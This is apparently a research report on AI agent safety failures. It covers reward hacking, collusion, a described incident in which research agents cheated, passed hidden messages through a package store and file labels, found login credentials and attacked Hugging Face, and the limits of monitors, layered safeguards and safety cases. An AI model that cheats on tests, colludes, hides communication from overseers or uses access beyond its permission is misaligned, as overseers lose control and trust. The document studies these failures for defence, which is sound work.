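| This agent's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, because waiting for approval is its best choice when the other agent is off. Waiting is also best if the other agent waits. But if the other acts without approval, an agent gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. Both agents may therefore act without approval and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both waited. With these numbers, an agent should act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

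This shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if even one such outcome is stable, although it is also stable for both agents to wait. Their example also concerns rivals. When agents share the same payoffs and know them, and the human always chooses well, waiting is never worse than acting. But teammates can still have rivals' incentives. DeepMind's agents were told to collaborate, but each problem went to whoever submitted first, so an agent that waited for the organisers to respond could lose the problem to another.

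Refusals can also fail to prevent the misuse of a group of agents. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other Claude agents. An agent that would refuse the whole job may accept a small part of it, and a monitor that checks each agent separately may not flag any of them.

A group may also be able to do more than its members can individually, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. By Anderson's account, such groups found about as many flaws as separate agents processing the same amount of text. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack concluded that its agents had achieved things one agent probably could not. Anderson suggests that coordination helps more in a real attack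 than in a search for flaws, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

### How far can a warning protect a group?

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It studies ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. One of six agents on a coding project began with a prompt to promote a cause, such as protecting whales or putting AI above humans. An automated search had refined the prompt to make it spread. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file ended up advocating the cause.

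Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy took hold among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When agents met in pairs and passed an idea down a chain, it often became milder. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

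This is probably weak evidence about cheating. Promoting whale conservation distracts a coding agent from its job, so a busy agent has a reason to ignore the idea, and idle agents were easier to infect. By contrast, a cheat helps the agent finish its job, and an accepted cheat comes with evidence that it works. Anderson adds that ideas built for an experiment may not resemble those that would arise and spread among real agents.

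General rules against cheating were also much less effective than Vaid's warnings, which named the faulty test. Vaid's agents and DeepMind's all had a general rule in their prompts. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But somebody has to find the fault before warning others about it, and at DeepMind the first agent to find it exploited it.

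## What evidence would tell a structural cause from one that can be patched?

"Structural" here means structural in method. A failure that comes back after a fix is evidence of a structural cause, though critics often treat it as proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the failure was to come back even if its cause could be patched.

### How much one recurrence proves

Suppose an observer starts at even odds between a structural and a patchable cause. The observer thinks a failure will recur within a year of a fix with probability 0.8 if the cause is structural and 0.2 if it is patchable. After a recurrence, the probability of a structural cause is

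(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so one recurrence raises it from 50% to 80%. A year without a recurrence would lower it to 20%.

The figure of 0.2 assumes that the fix removed the whole defect. If part of the defect remained, a patchable failure might well recur, say with probability 0.7. A recurrence would then raise the probability of a structural cause only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. Outsiders seldom know how complete a fix was. If they think it equally likely to have been complete or incomplete, a patchable failure recurs with probability 0.45, and a recurrence raises their probability of a structural cause to 64%.

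The message boards at OpenAI are an example. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store on 6 July. The first agents in the researchers' records started at about 21:00 UTC the next day, and within 20 hours some were exchanging messages by a new mechanism. OpenAI made the switch to repair the takeover of the store, not to stop the messaging, so the return of the messages is weak evidence about whether a fix aimed at the messaging would have worked. It does show that the agents did not depend on one way of leaving notes.

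### Six tests and how they can mislead

A failure caused by a shared method should appear wherever developers use that method, while one caused by a single company's mistake should not appear at other companies. But a mistake can also spread if developers train on one another's outputs. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which a "student" model cheated more after being trained on a cheating "teacher" model. Developers who buy the same faulty tasks may also share a failure that began in one place.

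Another test is whether the failure returns in a new form after a fix, which it should do only if the cause is structural. This test can mislead if the fix is incomplete or only seems to work, as when a penalised model stopped writing about its cheating but kept cheating. A long record of successful patches is also inconclusive. OpenAI says it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed and that some still slip through, which could happen with either kind of cause. It would be more informative to know whether new hacks turn up less often as more are patched.

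A structural failure should get worse with harder training and more capable models, while a patchable one should depend mainly on whether the defect is present. This test can mislead in both directions. A more capable model can do more of its tasks honestly, so it may cheat less overall even if it cheats more readily when stuck. It may also find more defects and so cheat more, even if a developer could patch each one. In IBM Research's experiments, more capable models exploited loopholes more often, but the researchers had planted the loopholes, so the results don't show how many real training contains.

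The most direct evidence comes from changing one element of training and keeping the rest the same. If the failure disappears in every form, that element was necessary for it. The cause is structural if the element is part of the training method, and can be patched if the element is a removable defect. If the failure persists, the element may still be a cause, because another cause may be enough on its own. For example, if agents can pass notes through either a package store or an outside website, closing only the store may change nothing, even though the store was a real cause. A failure can also seem to disappear but reappear when a particular cue is present, as some inoculated models' misconduct did.

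A competitive model that avoided the failure would show that there is a better method, which other developers could in principle copy. But it is hard to show that a model avoids the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's team experiments, but it cheated in about 30% of the runs that peralice designed to tempt it. If no model avoids the failure, this may only mean that no developer has tried very hard to prevent it.

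The last test is how much the fix reduces usefulness. Developers will probably adopt a fix that reduces it only slightly and may abandon one that reduces it a lot, in which case incentives make the failure structural. But some of the apparent loss may not be real. Opus 4.8's score fell when Cursor blocked access to published solutions, though the model was no worse at programming. Similarly, a shop that stops fixing prices loses profit without becoming less useful to its customers.

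### Different verdicts for reward hacking and collusion

The table applies these tests to results from earlier sections.

| Test | Reward hacking | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recur across developers? | Yes: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and smaller companies | Mostly: 10 of 12 models accepted secret tools (Zeng and Rudzicz) |
| Does it return after a fix? | After a partial repair, yes, through the remaining weakness; after a full repair, cheating fell to 3% (Beigi and colleagues) | If the reward stays, often: 69 of 90 runs with a new partner; once agents could obey the rule and do the job, 2 of 135 cases (Cahyono) |
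| Does it grow with pressure or capability? | With pressure, yes (Højmark and colleagues); with capability, no clear trend (AISI) | No clear trend: Fable 5 formed more cartels than Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 formed none (Andon Labs) |
| Does one element switch it on and off? | Yes, in controlled runs: 36.9% to 0.06% after task repair (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*) | For payoffs, yes: no reward, no collusion (Cahyono); for training, unclear |
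| Does a competitive method avoid it? | None shown | In some settings: GPT-5.5 accepted no cartel deals in five games (Andon Labs) |
| What does the fix cost? | Little in one test: cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of solved tasks (Thaman) | Perhaps a lot: profit fell from $10,937 to $2,992 when Anthropic dropped business training, though other causes probably contributed (Andon Labs) |

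For reward hacking, the results favour a cause in the present training method, which rewards outcomes on huge numbers of tasks, some with faults that a model can exploit. Reward hacking appears at every developer that researchers have examined closely, and it grows when training rewards it. The results also suggest an alternative, which is to repair tasks during training. This nearly eliminated cheating with little apparent downside, but nobody has shown that it works for the whole training of a frontier model. Until somebody does, developers can patch individual hacks but have no proven way to stop new ones from appearing. The six rows are not independent evidence, however. Several rest on small models and deliberate loopholes, and would all be wrong if small models are a poor guide to large ones.

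Collusion between competitors looks different, because changing the payoffs has the strongest effect on whether it happens. Training affects how readily a model colludes when it has the opportunity, but whoever sets the market's rules can often remove that opportunity. This kind of collusion can be patched where the rule-maker wants it to stop, but incentives make it structural where the people running the agents profit from it.

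Collusion within a team, like that of OpenAI's agents, depends partly on reward hacking, since agents with no tendency to cheat would have had little reason to plan a way of fooling the scorer. Interaction between agents also contributes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents so close and so similar that bad behaviour spreads among them faster. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in businesses, cites research in which coordination resembling collusion arose with "non-trivial frequency" and safeguards on individual agents did not prevent it. This is evidence against fixing agents one at a time, but not against remedies for the whole group, such as the safety lead that improved the software teams' results.

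### Was the July attack a "rare confluence"?

OpenAI's explanation depends on how often impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincide. If each was present in one evaluation in ten, independently of the others, all three would coincide in one evaluation in a thousand. But if nearly every large evaluation includes some impossible tasks, and the developer trains all its models to persist, all three would coincide almost every time agents can message each other, which is about one evaluation in ten.

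Nobody at OpenAI wanted impossible tasks, so each one is an accident, but having some is normal. OpenAI blames them on unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations. Even if a developer checked its tasks so well that each had only a 1% chance of a hidden fault, a set of 898, the size of ExploitGym, would have about nine faulty tasks on average. The chance of having none would be about one in 8,000.

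Removing every impossible task would probably have prevented this attack, since most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. It would not have removed the tendency to cheat. Models had already solved about 7% of the tasks discussed, and in Thaman's tests all 13 models cheated more when an honest solution merely took longer. A more realistic aim is for models to recognise a broken task and stop, which OpenAI now plans to reward.

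Developers train models to persist. OpenAI calls persistence "crucial for solving complex tasks" and found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, but often turned to more forbidden methods as time went on. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. With an hour each, they could hardly have organised a campaign against another company, but they could still have edited a test or looked up an answer, which takes only a few steps. Shorter budgets would also prevent some of the long, useful work that this training is meant to make possible.

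The channel is the most accidental of the three, since the agents' route depended on specific flaws in one piece of software. But the agents were interested in finding a channel because training had reinforced improvised messaging. Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating in other ways, such as writing notes in the labels attached to stored files, or requesting web pages with invented names so that the store would record the names. A few left files on outside services. Closing the main board would have left all of these routes open.

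Complete isolation would have made a large difference. The agent that founded the main board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. About a day later, another agent took up the search and quickly found two that worked. Without messages, the agent that wanted access could not have reached the one that obtained it. Thousands of agents would still have cheated separately, but they probably would have gotten less far.

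OpenAI is therefore right that the combination mattered, but the combination explains how the cheating grew so large, not why so many agents were trying to cheat. The list also omits that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards", a condition OpenAI mentions in its own summary of the incident.

That omission matters because the omitted condition may be the easiest to change. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness of a commercial product instead of the lighter ones used in research. This is good evidence that the setting strongly affects the behaviour. But if 2% of 30,000 agents, or 600, would attempt a break-in under the research setting, a hundredfold reduction would still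 leave six, and in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main board.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows its title from a theory that arose from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that two properties together make some accidents inevitable. The first is interactive complexity, where parts of a system can affect each other in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. The second is tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little slack for stopping it. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher, and a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

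In such a system, small failures that staff could handle separately can combine and defeat the safeguards. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even though they may be very rare. Fixing those four faults would not prevent a different combination from causing another accident. Perrow therefore recommends redesigning the riskiest systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, scaling them back, or abandoning them.

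On this theory, OpenAI could be right that the combination of conditions was rare but wrong to treat it as an outlier. Perrow also warns that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without examining the plants that had both and no accident. To support its explanation, OpenAI would need to count the other runs in which persistent agents had impossible tasks and a way to communicate, and report how many led to an attack. If there were many such runs and only one attack, some further condition must have mattered.

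By Perrow's own standard, though, the attack is a doubtful example of a normal accident, because in the purest case nobody does anything seriously wrong. Perrow excludes the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal and Chernobyl because large, avoidable mistakes caused them. OpenAI's staff had twice seen agents using a message board, and according to Axios, the responders in June knew agents were using it to move through the network. They understood what was happening well enough to stop it, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments and followed their training.

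*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits those warnings better. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had recorded damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting the same way under commercial pressure, with weak outside oversight and safety information failing to reach decision-makers. Such drift could easily make a message board look tolerable in June because it had done no obvious harm in May.

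Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because they were well-documented disasters, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Their explanation is also more hopeful than Perrow's in one respect. If the organisation is at fault, giving safety staff independent authority to stop a run might have prevented the attack without any change to how the models were trained, though the agents would still have been inclined to cheat.

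### The high-reliability reply, and where the analogy breaks

Some researchers think well-run organisations can avoid such accidents. The best-known early case for this comes from *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of flight operations on aircraft carriers. It presents carriers as a challenge to the prevailing view that most organisations doing hazardous work under tight coupling and time pressure "will fail spectacularly at some point". This school credits shared safety goals, constant training, learning from near misses, backup systems, and letting junior staff act on what they see.

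In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both normal accident theory and high-reliability research. They argue that the high-reliability researchers studied systems that were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. The high-reliability researchers described staff who had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Nobody has such knowledge of a frontier AI model. Carriers have also changed slowly over decades, while AI developers replace their models within months.

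Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow's theory considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. OpenAI's response to the attack simplifies the system by taking the package store away from the sandboxes, but also complicates it by adding several layers of detection. The extra layers help only if they do not share a weakness.

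The analogy with industrial accidents fails in a more basic way. In Perrow's accidents, failures combine by chance, so the worst combinations are rare. OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses, told one another what they found and combined the weaknesses. When thousands of agents are looking for such a combination, multiplying the small probabilities of separate faults gives an estimate that is far too low. Safety checks also work differently, because agents may respond to an expected check by trying to deceive the checker, which a reactor does not do. These agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they expected a stricter check.

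The Foundation for American Innovation is more optimistic, arguing that society may decide to accept such accidents and learn from them. It cites the Morris worm, a student's program that disabled about 6,000 computers in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet, and led to the first national computer emergency response team. The argument works for accidents that are small enough to survive and clear enough to understand. Perrow's case for abandoning a technology concerned systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, so the two positions conflict less than the foundation suggests. Somebody also has to act on what an accident teaches, and OpenAI already had two earlier message boards to learn from.

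Unlike reactor operators, AI developers can repeat an accident safely. OpenAI could run many copies of the same model, truly isolated from other systems, first with the impossible tasks removed and then with the channel removed, and count how many agents still try to break out. Its comparison of prompts and harnesses is a start, but it has reported no runs that remove the tasks or the channel. The experiment remains possible because OpenAI has kept the research model's weights in restricted storage.

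## What must a safeguard claim show before it deserves belief?

Until developers run such experiments and publish the results, outsiders must judge safeguards largely by what developers write about them. A safeguard claim is a public statement that a named safeguard reduces a named risk to a stated level. Companies in older hazardous industries support such claims with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both adopted the term in their safety policies.

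### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer might claim that agents in a test cannot reach the internet, and argue that each sandbox connects only to a package store, which can fetch only software on a fixed list. The evidence might include the network settings, the traffic logs and a report from hired attackers who tried to get out. A reader needs the argument to tell what the logs rule out, but the argument is only an assertion without them. Writing the argument down also makes it easier to find the weakest step, which was the package store in OpenAI's sandboxes.

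Britain first required safety cases under a 1965 law on licensing nuclear sites. At the time, regulators in most other industries prescribed specific precautions, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes how the approach spread. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The public inquiry led to 1992 regulations requiring safety cases offshore. Operators now had to identify the dangers of their own installations and show how they controlled them, rather than have them presumed safe until proved dangerous.

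This approach suits AI because no regulator could write detailed precautions for models that change every few months. But it also lets the organisation that wants to go ahead write the argument for doing so.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

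That inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found the safety case full of errors. The Military Aviation Authority lists several. According to the safety case, the area where the fire started had equipment to detect and put out fires, but it had neither. The safety case also stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews used it throughout flight. It estimated that fuel couplings would leak once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight on operational aircraft. It also left 40% of the identified hazards unresolved.

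Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, blamed an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this have no reason to look hard for dangers. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that very few of the engineers and crew at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed. Any of them could have corrected the mistake about the pipe. He called the result "paper safety", which had made people feel secure without making the aircraft safer.

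The inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. It said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. The armed services or their regulator, rather than contractors, should write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the idea behind the name survives. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes writing safety cases by looking for ways a system may be unsafe.

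Haddon-Cave's preference for in-house authors is compatible with demands for outside scrutiny of AI companies, because the people who know a system best can write the safety case while someone independent looks for flaws in it. For the Nimrod, contractors wrote the safety case instead, and the independent review missed its errors.

AI developers could repeat this failure. Feakins and colleagues object that developers usually start an AI safety case after the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test, but they argue mainly from design decisions made to prevent accidents. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a different criticism of safety cases, that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. There is also little proof that safety cases prevent accidents. *Safety Cases: An Impending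 Crisis?* finds plenty of research on how to write them but very little on whether they work. The best reason to ask for a safety case is that it gives critics something specific to challenge.

### What a clean test can support

Suppose a developer runs an agent *n* times and it never misbehaves. If the runs are independent and the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. If the developer then launches 30,000 agents, the clean record is still compatible with about 30 incidents. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

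A clean record proves less when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. If the model gives none in 520 attempts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

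More skilful testing can provide stronger evidence of safety. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the probability that the model is dangerous drops from 50% to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a standard test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. The attack's failure is informative only because the attack succeeds less often against safe models. If it succeeded against 90% of them too, its failure would be no evidence of safety.

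Engineers met this problem long before language models. Regulators commonly require that a critical system on an airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met such a standard. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t* hours without failing. The observer should give it a probability of

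*t*/(*t* + *s*)

of running for another *s* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To expect an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion already, which is about 114,000 years.

Other evidence narrows this gap only slightly. If a company's method has produced eight reliable products out of eight, an observer who began with no opinion should give the ninth a 90% chance of being reliable. Even that assumes the ninth resembles the others, which is doubtful for a new AI model. Repairs don't solve the problem either, because they can introduce new faults, and the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures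 less than fourfold.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Running 30,000 copies would accumulate a billion hours in about four years. But this works only if the copies count as independent trials.

### When 1,200 agents count as ten

Suppose 1,200 agents take part in a test, about as many as used OpenAI's main message board, and the correlation between any two agents' outcomes is 0.1. This is a fairly weak connection. If agents misbehave 10% of the time on average, learning that one has misbehaved raises the probability for another only to 19%. But the effect on the evidence is large. With *n* agents and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent trials that would measure the average rate equally well is

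*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 1,200/120.9 ≈ 10

Adding agents hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ. A million agents with the same correlation would also be worth about ten.

If all 1,200 behave well, the upper bound would be 0.25% for 1,200 independent trials and about 26% for ten. The 26% figure is only a rough guide, because the correct bound depends on what connects the agents and how strongly.

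In Vaid's networks of agents, 3,055 agents stayed honest on one programming problem. Treating them as independent trials would have put the estimated cheating rate below one in 1,000. On the other problem, under the same rules, cheating spread to nearly a third of the agents.

A model's awareness of being tested can have the same effect. If a model works out that it is being tested and decides to behave well throughout, its good behaviour on 10,000 prompts reflects a single decision, and more prompts of the same kind would add almost no evidence. A developer would learn more by varying the tasks, the instructions and the groups of agents. It should also report how many separate groups it tested, as well as how many agents.

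### When layers fail together

One way around the limits of testing is to use more than one safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance that no one should assume critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A plant that needs better protection must also have separate safety mechanisms. AI developers likewise layer safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

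Suppose a filter, a monitor and a network block each miss 5% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same multiplication in an example where techniques that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases.

Suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause alone lets through 0.5% of harmful actions. The remaining, independent misses coincide in only about 0.009% of cases, so the total is about 0.51%, some 40 times the figure for independent layers. Halving the independent misses, or adding a fourth layer with the same weakness, would reduce the total only to about 0.50%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection at particle accelerators,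 gives a similar formula for two barriers and recommends barriers that rely on different measurements, technologies and power sources. By that standard, two monitors that read the same transcript are a poor pair, because an agent that falsifies the transcript may fool both, whereas a network block does not depend on the transcript.

Layers can fail together even without a common defect, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of cheats are crude and each of three monitors misses 1% of these, while the other 10% are subtle and each monitor misses 41%. Each monitor then misses 5% of cheats overall. Even if the monitors' errors are independent within each kind of cheat, about 0.7% of cheats get past all three, and nearly all of those are subtle.

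*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the study with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failure. Using different models helped, but the failures were still far from independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. A developer who uses one model to watch another should therefore measure how often both fail on the same cases, rather than estimate it by multiplying their miss rates.

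### Five tests for a euphemism

"Safeguard" becomes a euphemism when the word suggests more protection than anybody has reason to believe in. No standard test for this exists. The five below are a synthesis of the failures described so far. A claim is suspect if:

1. the measure is not in force where the risk lies;
2. no result would count as its failure;
3. the evidence for it comes from another setting;
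4. the standard moves after a failure; or
5. no outsider can check it.

A safeguard claim that fails the first test fails altogether, because a measure that is not in force provides no protection. The Nimrod had no fire suppression equipment. OpenAI had a chain-of-thought monitor but was not running it on the July tests. A developer that lists its safeguards should therefore say where each one operates, including in internal tests and training runs.

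A developer can easily describe a safeguard so that no result would count against it. For example, it can treat few alerts from a monitor as a sign that the model behaves well, and many alerts as a sign that the monitor works. To make its claim about the monitor testable, the developer could plant 100 cheats and announce beforehand that it will withdraw the claim if the monitor misses more than ten.

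Relying on evidence from another setting is the hardest of these problems to avoid, because every test differs somewhat from real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. OpenAI's comparison of research and product settings suggested that the difference can be enormous with AI agents. A developer should state how its test differed from the setting its claim covers, and ideally show that the difference does not matter.

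Changing a standard after a failure can be reasonable, since a failure often reveals that the old standard was too lax. But a change that turns the failure into a pass should arouse suspicion. The *Challenger* engineers made this kind of change, apparently without noticing, as they grew more tolerant of damaged seals.

A safeguard that outsiders can't check may still work, and developers sometimes have good reasons not to publish details that would help attackers. But they can give an outside examiner confidential access, and if they refuse, other people have only their word that the safeguard works. The examiner must also check the safeguard itself, because confirming that a company followed its procedure for approving a monitor doesn't show whether the monitor catches anything.

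These failings can occur without anyone lying. The people who produced the Nimrod's safety case seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe. The sociologist Lee Clarke made a similar point in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which called many plans for disasters such as huge oil spills and nuclear war "fantasy documents" because they rested on little relevant experience and served mainly to reassure the public that somebody was in control. Planners often made an unfamiliar disaster look manageable by comparing it to a familiar one, and so relied on evidence from another setting. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing can become a ritual in which auditors examine an organisation's systems of control more than the work itself. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in audits of military safety cases.

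A more recent term is "safetywashing", which *Safetywashing* (2024) defines as presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. The study compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A better score on such a benchmark may be real and useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes often does less harm. But it is weak evidence that a particular safeguard worked, because the next model would probably have scored higher anyway. To credit the safeguard, a developer needs to compare the same model with and without it.

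### What a partial safeguard is worth

Imperfect safeguards can still be valuable, even though a critic could use this arithmetic to dismiss almost any of them. Thaman's repairs to a testing environment prevented most of the cheating there, which is a large benefit even though it is not evidence about rare disasters. A monitor that catches half of all attempted break-ins prevents half of them, as long as agents do not learn to avoid it. If critics treat every imperfect safeguard as worthless, developers may stop reporting miss rates, or spend money on documents that satisfy the critics instead of on the safeguards.

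Demanding proof can also cause deaths. Despite their doubts about software, Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes, so even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Kaur similarly argues that a clean result on a safety benchmark is strong evidence when the harm is common, and rejects the view that these benchmarks are close to worthless.

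These are good reasons to use partial safeguards, but not to exaggerate what they do. A developer might write, "Our monitor caught 76 of 100 planted cheats in coding tests last month. We have not tried it on agents that know about it." This modest claim can be true and useful even though the monitor missed 24 cheats. If the developer instead writes that "robust, layered safeguards" protect its agents, the monitor is no better, but readers may reasonably assume that somebody has dealt with the other 24.

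That assumption affects what people do next. The Military Aviation Authority observes that the false statement about the Nimrod's fire equipment could have discouraged anyone from thinking further about fire. An inflated number can do similar damage. Suppose a company is willing to accept one harmful action a year that gets past all three of its layers. If it believes the layers together miss 0.0125% of attempts, it will conclude that it can tolerate 8,000 attempts a year. If the true figure is 0.51%, about 41 of those attempts will succeed instead of one, even though the layers stop more than 99% of them.

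## How have developers' safeguard claims held up when checked?

Most of the safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe exist, and they probably do some good. The companies' specific claims about them are harder to believe, because the evidence often comes from a different setting or from tests that nobody outside the company has repeated. The five tests for a euphemism help find the weak point in each claim.

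### What OpenAI says would have caught the attack

OpenAI argues in its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face that the safeguards in its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It makes a similar claim about the monitoring it has expanded since.

| Measure | OpenAI's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on hacking requests | Would have flagged the high-risk output | Tests of the filters |
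| Product instructions and harness | Attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | Preliminary experiments, using an evaluation built after the attack |
| Automatic review | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | A replay of some runs from the attack |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach | A retrospective estimate |

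None of these measures was in force in the July tests. OpenAI's reason for switching off the filters does not explain why the agents were not monitored, because monitoring would not have lowered their scores. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI's safeguard claims may well be true of its customers' agents, but the measures they describe did not protect against the attack that took place.

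The 100-fold figure also has problems. OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's harness and system prompt in one passage, but gives an equivalent figure for Codex, its coding agent, in another. It may have tested both products, or one of the references may be a mistake. OpenAI writes that the rate "can" drop this far, which may not be the average result, and it doesn't give the underlying rates. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but among 30,000 agents the first leaves 150 attempted break-ins and the second leaves three. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the agents in this evaluation could message one another, as the attackers could.

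In automatic review, a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out, and then blocks it or asks the user. Catching most dangerous actions could be enough, because an attack usually takes several. If the reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each one, an agent that needs five succeeds about 1% of the time. But roughly 700 agents joined the attack, so about seven would succeed, and the agents shared what they learned. A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, and these agents were good at finding another way. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and a reviewer that flagged every action would have caught all the dangerous ones, so this result alone is a weak test of whether the safeguard would fail.

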